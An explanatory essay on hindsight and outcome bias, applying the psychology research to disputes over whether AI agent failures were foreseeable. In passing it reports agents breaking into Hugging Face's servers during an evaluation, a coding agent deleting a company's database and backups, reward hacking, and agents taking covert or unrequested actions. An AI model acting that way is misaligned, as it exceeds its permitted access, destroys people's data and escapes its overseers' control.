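# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI agent failures were foreseeable

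## What hindsight bias is and what "foreseeable" can mean

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. Psychologists have found it in elections, medical diagnoses, court cases and sport, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The topic is now relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. Agents can delete files and send messages, so their failures can do damage, and after a bad failure people tend to argue about whether somebody should have foreseen it.

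In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation (a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do). Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, listed five things about the incident that the author had been "very wrong about".

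Both statements are hard to check. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, may well be right about what developers used to tell each other in private, but an expectation that nobody wrote down looks the same afterwards as one that people only think they had. Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident, admits to being surprised. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember less surprise than they felt, which is some reason to believe the admission. But it is still one person's memory of an earlier view, published after that view had changed.

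### A gap between two groups

Suppose researchers give some engineers a two-page description of an agent, its task and the barriers around it, and ask how likely the agent is to get past the barriers. The average answer is 20%. Other engineers read the same description with a final line saying that the agent did get past. The researchers ask them to answer as though they had never seen that line, and their average is 35%. The engineers who didn't know the outcome are the foresight group, those who did are the hindsight group, and the 15-point gap between their averages in this invented example is the hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) credit Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with opening this line of research.

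Hindsight bias can be measured without knowing the true probability. Even if 20% was far too low and any competent engineer should have said 60%, the gap between the estimates would still show that one line of text had influenced people who were trying to ignore it. A finding of hindsight bias therefore shows that an estimate from people who know the outcome can't replace one from people who don't, but the event may still have been foreseeable.

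The same thing can happen within one person. Roese and Vohs imagine a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter looks back and puts the August chances at 80% or more.

People who say they "knew it all along" may be doing one or more of three things. They may misremember their own prediction, which a researcher can detect only by comparing the memory with an answer recorded at the time. They may come to see the event as inevitable, which is a belief about the world that nothing else could have happened in the circumstances. Or they may come to see it as foreseeable, which is a belief about what they themselves could have worked out. Roese and Vohs sum these up as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

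Researchers used to treat distorted memory, impressions of inevitability and impressions of foreseeability as one phenomenon. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) tested that assumption in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, mainly on political elections, and found little support for it. Distorted memories and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated, usually differed in size and sometimes moved in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs instead arrange the components in a hierarchy, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, so that believing an event was foreseeable also means believing it was inevitable. They concede that the evidence for this hierarchy is sparse, and the link between foreseeability and inevitability looks doubtful, since one can call a wet afternoon in November predictable without thinking it inevitable. People can also see an event as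 inevitable but unforeseeable, as they did after Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympics, according to a study cited by Blank, Musch and Pohl.

That combination also occurs after agent failures. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed systemic failures in AI infrastructure, which Crane said had made the incident "not only possible but inevitable" (Euronews, 2026). Crane presumably did not foresee the deletion, or the agent would not have had the access it needed. This does not contradict Crane's statement, which is about the conditions that led to the deletion. A critic who hears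 "inevitable" and replies "then you should have known" is confusing inevitability with foreseeability.

Self-interest affects the components of hindsight bias differently. Roese and Vohs review studies in which people who felt in control of a situation that went wrong claimed that they could never have seen it coming, which helps them avoid blame. Bystanders to a defeat tended to claim that they just knew, which makes them look knowledgeable. After an agent failure, the developer is like the people who felt in control and most commentators are like the bystanders, so the two sides would probably disagree even if they had held identical opinions the week before. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face break-in as "unprecedented", reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), is not necessarily an example of this pattern, because the word means only that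 nothing like it had happened before, and such an event can still be widely expected.

### Judging the decision by the result

People often confuse hindsight bias with outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference with the example of a surgeon whose patient dies after a risky operation. An observer shows hindsight bias if they now think the death was easy to foresee, and outcome bias if they now think the surgeon was incompetent, regardless of the odds.

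Experiments can isolate outcome bias by telling participants the odds, so that hindsight can't inflate their estimate of the risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, did this with 20 students. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although both versions stated the 8% risk. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered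 replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

Baron and Hershey thought the two biases could work as a chain, in which the outcome makes a disaster look foreseeable and that apparent foreseeability makes the decider look foolish. They thought this could happen alongside the outcome's direct effect on how people judge the decider. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested for the chain by surveying 282 people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Olympics. Respondents rated the earlier decision to award the Games to London more highly if they thought the Games were a success and, separately, if they thought a good result had been foreseeable. The study found no sign that seeing the Games as a success raised ratings by making a good result look foreseeable. These are correlations from a single event that most respondents thought had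 gone well, so they do not rule out a chain after a disaster. They do suggest that correcting people's sense of the odds may not remove much of the blame.

### What an outcome can rightly teach

People should still learn from failures. An owner who cuts off an agent's access to the backups the day after it deletes them is acting sensibly. Roese and Vohs argue that hindsight is useful for present action and future plans, but misleads when people use it to judge somebody who did not have it. Their example is a malpractice suit in which a physician missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later film on which the growth is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen the tumour. The later film is an excellent guide to treating the patient now, but the first physician did not have it when reading the earlier one.

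We learn more from a single outcome when we knew less beforehand. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. If we don't know the proportion of red cards, we learn something about it by drawing a few. If we know the deck is an ordinary one and we put each card back, we learn nothing about it from the draws, however odd the run. AI agents are closer to the unknown deck, so a developer may be right to change their view of how the system works after an agent's first serious failure, but the failure doesn't change what the developer had on file the day before.

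Hedden, however, argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning an outcome can be a good reason to think the earlier evidence pointed to it. Outsiders seldom have all the evidence that the insiders had. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the fact that an event happened is some reason to think the insiders had signs of it. Even an observer who has every document may still be unsure what conclusion they support. For example, a statistician with a patient's data might not remember which of two formulas is right, where one makes cancer nearly certain and the other makes it very improbable. If the patient turns out to have cancer, the statistician should put more trust in the first formula, and so should conclude that the old data had pointed to cancer.

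The argument is sound, but the size of the shift it justifies depends on how unsure the observer was beforehand. Suppose an observer thinks that an agent's chance of escaping its test environment was either 5% or 10%, and finds the two equally credible. The average is 7.5%. After one escape, the higher figure deserves twice the weight of the lower, because it made the escape twice as likely, and the average rises by less than one point, to 8.3%. If the two equally credible figures were instead 1% and 39%, one escape should raise the average from 20% to about 38%. So a gap of 15 points between two groups does not by itself prove that anybody reasoned badly.

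Hedden acknowledges that this defence is partial, since people can shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them to protect their self-esteem. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists have often recognised the point and designed their studies around it, and that ample evidence for both biases remains. This disagreement about rationality matters less in disputes over AI failures if the question is what people who did not know the outcome would have said. In the invented experiment the answer was 20%, so a hindsight group that says 35% is wrong even if its estimate is reasonable.

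A similar dispute concerns memory. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, Dorst considers people who first give a claim a probability of 60% and later, having learned more, recall having given it 70%. Dorst thinks this shift is reasonable when it is unclear exactly what their earlier opinion was. A reader on LessWrong objected that the earlier probability is a fixed quantity, and that replacing it with today's estimate is about as far from rational as one can get. Both have a point. Even if the earlier probability is fixed, people can be unsure what it was, and new evidence can then bear on it. But this defence works only while the earlier opinion is unclear, so it doesn't cover someone who wrote down 60% and can check.

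### Four claims in one word

Foreseeability is the degree to which an event could have been expected from the information available before it. It depends on whose information is considered, since a developer with the test logs could expect things that a newspaper reader could not. A person who calls an agent's failure foreseeable may also mean any of several claims, some of which can be true while others are false: that the model was capable of the act, that it was inclined to do it, that some failure of this kind would occur, or that this particular one would.

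Capability is usually the easiest to establish, because evaluations measure it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it is unsurprising that the models could carry out such an attack, but treats their choice to do so as a separate matter and grants that the exact details would have been hard to predict. The piece appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so its author knew the outcome, but it relies on benchmark results and expert assessments from before the disclosure, which readers can check.

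Judging whether a model is inclined to do something takes different evidence from judging whether it can, because a model may be able to leave its test environment and hardly ever try. Toner writes that agents show a strong tendency towards "reward hacking", which means fulfilling the goals people set them in unintended ways, sometimes by outright cheating. That is a reason to expect cheating in general, but it doesn't establish how often a given model would cheat by attacking another company, and that rate makes a large difference to the forecast. If an observer is certain that a model can break out, thinks there is a 10% chance that it will try during some test, and gives the barriers a 50% chance of failing if it does, then the chance of a break-out is 5%. That observer could later say truthfully that they knew the model could break out and also that they did not think it would.

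The claim that some failure of this kind would occur is different again, and often much safer. Chandler, in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That is nearly four a day, so anyone who predicted another in April 2026 was very likely to be right. But the count covers such a wide class of cases that it is almost no help in estimating the chance of a break-in at a particular company. Forecasts can have the same limit. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, published a dated prediction in August 2026, which is more than most commentators do. The prediction is about a kind of incident, not a particular one, so a later disaster could confirm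 the general warning without showing that anyone had expected that disaster.

Suppose an agent could fail in 20 different ways during a year, each with a probability of 5% and independent of the others. The chance of avoiding all 20 failures is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. After a failure, a commentator who says that some failure was likely and a developer who says that this particular one was unlikely can both be right, because the commentator is referring to the 64% and the developer to the 5%.

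Independence is a doubtful assumption for agents that run on the same model, since one flaw may make several failures possible at once. If all 20 failures always happened together, the chance of seeing any of them in a given year would be 5%. If no two could ever happen in the same year, it would be 100%. The level of detail in the description also matters. If the possibilities are split into 100 independent ones at 1% each, the chance of at least one barely changes, at 63%, but whichever one occurs now looks much more unlikely. The same failure can therefore seem impossible to expect if it is described in enough detail, or obvious if it is described loosely enough.

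This partly reconciles the two reactions to the Hugging Face break-in. Toner wrote of "an incident like this", which describes a class of incidents, while Cotra listed specific details. They could both be right. How much foresight it took to expect such an incident depends on how broad a class Toner meant.

A low probability also doesn't settle what the developer should have done. Roese and Vohs note that many legal systems judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, and a developer can know that a failure has a 5% chance of happening. If the harm would be grave and the precaution is easy, a 5% chance is enough reason to take it. A developer who knew the risk and left the barriers weak can't use the low probability as a defense. If that developer had instead taken every sensible precaution, the failure may have been bad luck.

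## Experiments that compare people who know the outcome with people who do not

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two main ways. In a hypothetical design, such as the invented experiment with two groups of engineers, people who know the outcome are asked to answer as if they didn't. In a memory design, people predict an outcome and try to recall their prediction after learning what happened. Roese and Vohs give the example of football fans who estimate the chance of a home win before a game.

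The hypothetical design tests how well people can imagine not knowing something, while the memory design tests how well they can recall an opinion they held, which the researcher can check against a record. Disputes about agent failures involve both tasks. A commentator who says that any competent engineer would have expected a failure is attempting the hypothetical task, and one who says "I expected it" is attempting the memory task.

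### One story with four endings

The hypothetical design goes back to Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which reports three experiments with students in Israel. The first used short passages about four real events that the students were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the therapy of two patients called Mrs Dewar and George. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false. About 370 students took part, in groups of 20 or fewer.

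The passage about the war gives reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fighting in mountains that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students divided 100% probability among the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate with no ending | Average estimate from students who read that this outcome occurred |
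|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won the war, but whether an ending was true made little difference to the students' ratings. Fischhoff ran the war and the riot with two sets of students each, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, students who read an ending rated it as more probable than students who read none did, by 3.6 to 23.4 points and by 10.8 on average. One passage can't support four incompatible outcomes, so the students were not just getting better at judging what the evidence supported.

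Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Slightly over 70% rated it more likely than the students without an ending did on average. Hindsight bias in this experiment raised the average estimate, but the groups' estimates still overlapped a great deal.

Fischhoff also expressed the shift as a change in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average, being told the ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. For example, doubling the odds of a 20% estimate, which are 1 to 4, raises it to about 33%. The factor varied between 1.2 and 3.5 and tended to be largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Some of that pattern may be a statistical artifact, because the factor looks large when the group that wasn't told an ending happens to give low estimates.

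The endings also changed how the students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among students who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those given no ending. The remark that the campaign was not glorious averaged 5.89 among students who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.61 among those who read of a British one. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. People who search an agent's logs after a failure have the same problem, since they know which lines to look for.

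This first experiment doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. Nobody had asked the students to disregard the outcome, and Fischhoff accepts that a person could learn something about colonial wars from hearing who won one. Hedden defends this kind of updating as reasonable. To show an error, Fischhoff had to ask people for the estimate they would have given without knowing the outcome.

### Trying to ignore the ending

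In the second experiment, 80 statistics students read all four stories, each with an ending, and Fischhoff told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who had read no ending in 13 of 16 cases, by an average of 9.2 points. The average gap had been 10.8 points when students were not told to ignore the ending, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The endings also affected the students' relevance ratings. For example, students told to ignore a British victory thought they would have noticed the importance of the officers' caution even without knowing about the victory.

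In the story of George, four groups each read a different ending and gave it a probability. The four figures were 41.8%, 35.9%, 57.3% and 19.6%, which add up to about 155%. They should have added up to about 100%, because only one of the endings could occur and all four groups were trying to answer as if they did not know the ending.

The experiment's comparison group is weak because Fischhoff reused answers from students in the first experiment who weren't told an ending, some of whom were at a different university. The effect also varied by story. The average gap was 13 or 14 points in the two therapy cases but barely more than one for the war, where two of the four endings slightly lowered the estimate. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people.

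The third experiment supports that reading and corrects the comparison. Fischhoff asked 94 students from one class to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know what had happened, had answered. Some of the 94 read an ending and some didn't. Those who read one guessed higher estimates than those who didn't in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average, and this time the results for the war story followed the same pattern as the others. People seem to guess what others thought by asking what they would have thought. Commentators who say what a developer must have expected are making the same kind of guess, usually without any answers from people who didn't know the outcome to check it against.

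### Recalling a recorded prediction

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used the memory design to test whether people also misreport opinions they had actually expressed. Students in Israel estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China or the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, for instance that Nixon would meet Mao at least once or that the United States and the Soviet Union would agree on a joint space programme. They did not know that their memory would be tested. After the trip, the researchers asked them to write down the same probabilities again or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. In a final questionnaire, the students reported which of the events they believed had happened.

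For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students overestimated the probabilities they had originally given more often than they underestimated them. A longer delay probably made this more common. The share was 67% among students who recalled their predictions within about two weeks and 84% among those who did so after three to six months, although the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

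The bias was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Hindsight bias should make people remember giving such events a lower probability than they did, but only 57% of the students tended to do this, which could easily be chance. Among 41 students who answered about both trips, around 60% tended to remember giving these events a higher probability than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that the trips were known more for what did not happen than for what did, so students may have remembered being surprised when nothing happened. If this holds for AI agents, people would misremember their expectations less after an evaluation in which the agent behaved well than after one in which it did something dramatic.

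The distortion could be large. The researchers fitted lines to the typical recalled value for each original value. On those lines, someone who had given an event a 30% chance would recall about 65% if they later believed that it had happened, and about 26% if they believed that it had not. Hindsight may not account for the whole gap. People who have forgotten an answer drift back towards what they would usually say about the event, and the events that happened were often ones that most students had considered likely. Some of the points used to fit the lines were based on five judgements or fewer.

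These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% may learn the lesson that they should prepare better for events at 50%, and will be caught out by the next one at 30%. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the experiment in a text for intelligence analysts and remarks that analysts, too, rarely let themselves appear very surprised.

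After the trips, the researchers asked another 64 students, who had made no predictions, what they would have predicted. Their answers erred in much the same way when compared with the typical predictions of the other students. The comparison is rough, but Fischhoff and Beyth concluded from it that stating a prediction does little to keep a person's later account of it accurate. So an engineer who made a forecast before an evaluation has to look it up rather than rely on memory.

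### Judging the results of experiments

*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) is the work closest to the evaluation of AI agents, since an evaluation is an experiment. It concerns the complaint that a study found only what everybody already knew and so need not have been done. Evaluators hear the same complaint when an agent misbehaves in a test.

Participants read how scientific experiments were designed. The foresight group did not know the results and answered questions about how surprising one possible result would be and how likely a repeat of the experiment would be to find it again. The hindsight group read that this result had occurred and answered the same questions. They were less surprised than the foresight group and more confident that a repeat would find the same result.

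This comparison avoids much of the problem that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. In the 1975 experiments, only the hindsight groups had the extra information that an outcome provides. Here the foresight group supposes that the result occurred and the hindsight group knows that it did, so both can draw the same lessons from it. For example, engineers who only imagine a test result might say that a second test has a 50% chance of repeating it, while engineers who read that the result is real might say 65%. That difference is hard to justify, and people who overrate the chance of a repeat will see less need to run the test again.

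Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the effect, without removing it, by making people consider how the research could have turned out differently. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* that the groups also differed in how many results they considered. In the first of the three experiments, the foresight group thought about two opposite results and the hindsight group about only one. In the second, the foresight group thought about one result, while the hindsight group thought about two because it had to explain how the opposite result could have come about. The bias is larger when both groups consider one result than when both consider two. So part of what looks like an effect of knowing the result may come from never having thought about another one.

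In their new experiments, Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias. They gave 112 online workers, and then 166 psychology students, short descriptions of four published studies on subjects such as television and delayed speech in toddlers, or changing one's answers on a test. Some participants did not learn the result, some learned only the result, and some learned the result and read an explanation of it. All of them then explained how the opposite result might have arisen before rating their surprise and the chance that the finding would replicate.

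Among the online workers, those who did not know the results reported the most surprise for all four studies, as expected, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one study. Among the students, for all four studies, those who had read both the result and an explanation were slightly more surprised on average than those who had read neither, though these differences may be due to chance. Ratings of whether a finding would replicate differed reliably in one of eight cases.

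Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining the opposite result removed the bias. They can't be sure, because every participant had to do it, so the study couldn't measure the bias without it. The groups were also small, with 40 to 55 people in each. A study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a bias as large as others have reported for this kind of material.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

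Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two of these classic experiments with far more people. They ran Fischhoff's second experiment from 1975, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608. They found hindsight bias in both, with an average effect size (d) of 0.60 for the stories in the first and 0.40 for the scientific results in the second.

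The measure d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation within a group, which describes how widely answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, a d of 0.60 means a gap of 15 points and a d of 0.40 means a gap of 10. With a d of 0.40, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 66% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

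Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in a preprint called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil and did not find the effect. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. The replication atlas of FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, lists the replication as "failed", meaning that the difference between people with and without outcome knowledge was not statistically significant. A difference that size could easily have arisen by chance, but the result doesn't establish that the bias was zero. When Seda and colleagues pooled all their comparisons in an extra analysis, they found a small effect in the usual direction (d = 0.12). The confidence interval they give, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided, and one of these numbers may be a misprint.

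Small samples are unlikely to explain the failure if the true effect is as large as Chen and colleagues found. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, one without an ending and four with different endings, as Fischhoff did for each story, each group had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but a d of 0.40 only about 75% of the time. The Brazilian result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.60, but would not be very surprising if the true effect were much smaller. The two samples differed in nationality and probably in much else, and nobody has shown which difference mattered. The choice of story may have contributed, since the size of the bias in the 1975 experiment depended heavily on the story.

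The atlas lists a third replication of the 1975 paper, *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)* by Pinto (2024), and marks it as failed too. That would make two failures and one success, but Pinto's study may be an earlier account of the same project as the Brazilian preprint, which would leave one failure and one success. Both looked for a connection with symptoms of depression, and they report the main result in almost the same words. Seda and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the 1975 study had only one published replication, presumably the one by Chen and colleagues.

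The atlas lists only one replication of the 1977 paper, a successful one by Chen and colleagues. Munnich and colleagues note that it repeated only the experiment in which the hindsight group never had to consider the opposite result, so it doesn't show whether the bias survives when people do consider it. The atlas omits another online replication of the same experiment. That one was done for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and Davis deposited its data in *The Psychology of Experimental Surprises*.

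Since the 1975 paper, researchers have looked for hindsight bias with many other materials and methods, so the case for it does not depend on that paper alone.

### How large a shift to expect

Two meta-analyses found a modest average effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's estimates, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 for two groups of equal size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The interval is narrow because there are so many studies, and it does not measure how much the bias varies between situations. Only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished, so if researchers who found no effect tended not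 to publish, the true average is lower.

Both reviews found unusually large effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, and smaller effects for real events and case histories. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A damaging failure by an AI agent is a real event with a bad outcome, so the effect should be somewhat smaller than average. However, Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation, and a published incident report usually includes one.

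Familiarity with the task also changes the size of the effect, according to Christensen-Szalanski and Willham. They estimate that the share of people who would make a different decision because of hindsight bias ranges from none to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. They thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature commonly assumed, but that an effect this small could still be important in some situations. In a dispute over a single agent failure, most people might reach the same verdict with or without hindsight bias, but a regulator or an insurer that judges hundreds of cases would get a noticeable number of them wrong.

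Fischhoff is more concerned about the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff's 2025 review, concludes that the bias appears in many kinds of experiment and in many situations outside the laboratory, and that it makes people unduly harsh on themselves and others. It also concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, which fits the 1975 finding that telling people to ignore the ending did not work. The two assessments are compatible, because a shift of ten points will often leave a single decision unchanged, but someone who adds ten points to the probability of every event they look back on will find the past much less surprising than it was.

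When people who don't know the outcome would give a real event a 20% to 60% chance, people who know it happened will probably rate that chance about five to fifteen percentage points higher. This range is my estimate from the 1975 shifts, the replications and the two meta-analyses, and individual studies have found both smaller and larger shifts. The shift may disappear for events that didn't happen, or when people have just explained how things could have gone differently.

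The figure applies to averages, so it can't be used to correct one person's claim. If a commentator says after a failure that they would have given it a 60% chance, subtracting ten points does not recover the estimate they would have given beforehand. They may be among the many people who show no bias, or their estimate may have shifted by 40 points.

Very unlikely events are the hardest to draw conclusions about. The lowest average estimate in the 1975 experiments was 6.3%, which students who had not read an ending gave for one outcome of George's therapy. The average was 12.3% among students who read that this outcome had happened, and 19.6% among those who read it but were trying to ignore it. A developer might put the chance of a serious agent failure far lower, at one in a thousand. If knowing the outcome triples the odds, people looking back will put the chance at about 0.3%, and nobody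 will call the failure foreseeable. If it adds ten points, they will put it at about 10%, and the developer will look reckless. Fischhoff and Beyth's students did call some events impossible, but few of those events happened, so their answers are a poor guide to whether tripling the odds or adding ten points is closer to the truth.

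## Why outcome knowledge changes judgement, and which remedies have worked in tests

Fischhoff told some students to ignore an ending, but it still influenced them about as much as it influenced students who got no such instruction. Psychologists have several explanations for why people find this hard. Blank, Musch and Pohl think no single one covers all the findings, probably because more than one process is involved. The explanations point to different remedies. A written record of an earlier estimate would help someone whose memory of it has shifted, but it might do little for someone who remembers the estimate accurately and now thinks it was foolish.

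### Rebuilding a forgotten answer

People often can't retrieve an old estimate, so they work it out again from what they know about the subject, and by then they know more. For example, an engineer might think an agent is unlikely to escape from a test machine, partly because they believe the machine has no internet access. The agent then escapes, and the engineer concludes that the machine was probably connected. When a colleague asks a month later what they had expected, the engineer goes through the same considerations, but with the new belief about internet access, and arrives at a higher chance of escape without sensing any error.

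Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?*, built a computer model of knowledge updating. It accounted for about 75% of the cases in which recalled answers had moved towards the outcome or away from it. More direct support comes from experiments in which people learn facts about a subject but not the answers to the questions they were asked. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, had people estimate the populations of countries. Their memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only the populations of other countries, and they got better at estimating the populations of countries that were new to them. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, found the same pattern when 300 people estimated the sugar content of foods.

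In an experiment published in 2022, students at Heidelberg University managed something very like recovering the answers they would have given without knowing the outcome, at least on average. That shouldn't be possible if the outcome permanently changes the knowledge that people use to rebuild an answer.

On the anchoring account, people trying to recall an earlier estimate start from the correct answer, move away from it, and stop too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. Their knowledge of the subject need not change. In an experiment cited by Blank, Musch and Pohl, people who had learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remembered their own earlier estimates as closer to 300 than they had been. Both anchoring and updating predict this result.

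A test that separates anchoring from updating supports updating. Kreis (2021) gave 292 participants different kinds of numerical feedback. Relevant numbers produced hindsight bias, but numbers presented as film budgets did not. If an anchor worked just by being the last number a person saw, the label should not have mattered. Anchoring may still contribute when the number is relevant. Blank and Nestler's *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* compares two computer models, one of which combines anchoring with a change in which memories come to mind.

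### A story that leads to the outcome

Both of those accounts are mainly about memory, so they don't fully explain why an outcome comes to look necessary. The causal account starts from the fact that people who learn an outcome look for its causes. Roese and Vohs describe an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that people looking ahead can see that many causes might combine to produce many outcomes, but people looking back start from the one outcome that occurred and trace its causes. They lose sight of the other outcomes those causes could have produced, and of the part that chance played.

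A 1995 experiment by Wong, summarised by Munnich and colleagues, supports this account. Participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study, they saw either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Explanations made the results seem more obvious.

Munnich and colleagues' own experiments are harder to reconcile with the causal account. The researchers expected people who had read a result and an explanation to have more trouble explaining the opposite result. Among the online workers, the averages mostly went the other way, and for three of the four studies, people who knew neither the result nor the explanation found the task hardest. Among the students, the averages went in the expected direction, but the differences could have been due to chance. Here too, explaining the opposite result may have hidden an effect.

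### Surprise

Researchers disagree about whether surprise reduces hindsight bias or increases it. Some argue that people use their surprise as evidence about what they would have predicted, so they think they would have foreseen an outcome that felt unsurprising but never could have foreseen a shocking one. Others argue that surprise makes people search for an explanation, which then makes the outcome look predictable.

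In *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, Ash (2006) tested these ideas on 133 students. They read balanced evidence about a fictional tennis match or an ancient battle and marked on a scale who they thought would win. They then learned the result. Some also read arguments by fans or historians that favoured the winner, and others read arguments that favoured the loser. The arguments contained no new facts. A week later the students tried to recall their original marks.

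Students who had read arguments for the loser were the most surprised by the result, and their memories shifted the most towards the actual winner. The effect size (d) was 0.48 in this group, compared with 0.25 both for those who read arguments for the winner and for those who read none. Reminders that the other side might have won seem to have made the bias worse, which fits the idea that surprise sets off a search for an explanation. But the evidence is weak, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Ash calculated that the experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of this kind. Ash also did not check whether the surprised students had found an explanation.

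Roese and Vohs conclude from a larger set of studies that a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. If they find none, they feel that nobody could have expected the outcome, and the bias may shrink or reverse. So the same agent failure could look unforeseeable on the day it happens and obvious a week later, when somebody has published the cause, even though no one has learned anything new about what the developer knew beforehand.

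### Ease and self-image

People may also take the ease of explaining an outcome as a sign that it was likely all along, when the explanation may come easily only because they know how things ended. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people how else a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended. Some had to list 4 possibilities and others 12. Coming up with 12 was hard and increased the bias, apparently because people concluded that few other outcomes were possible. When they put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, the effect disappeared and tended to reverse. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), people who furrowed their brows while considering alternatives, as one does when concentrating hard, also rated the known outcome as more likely.

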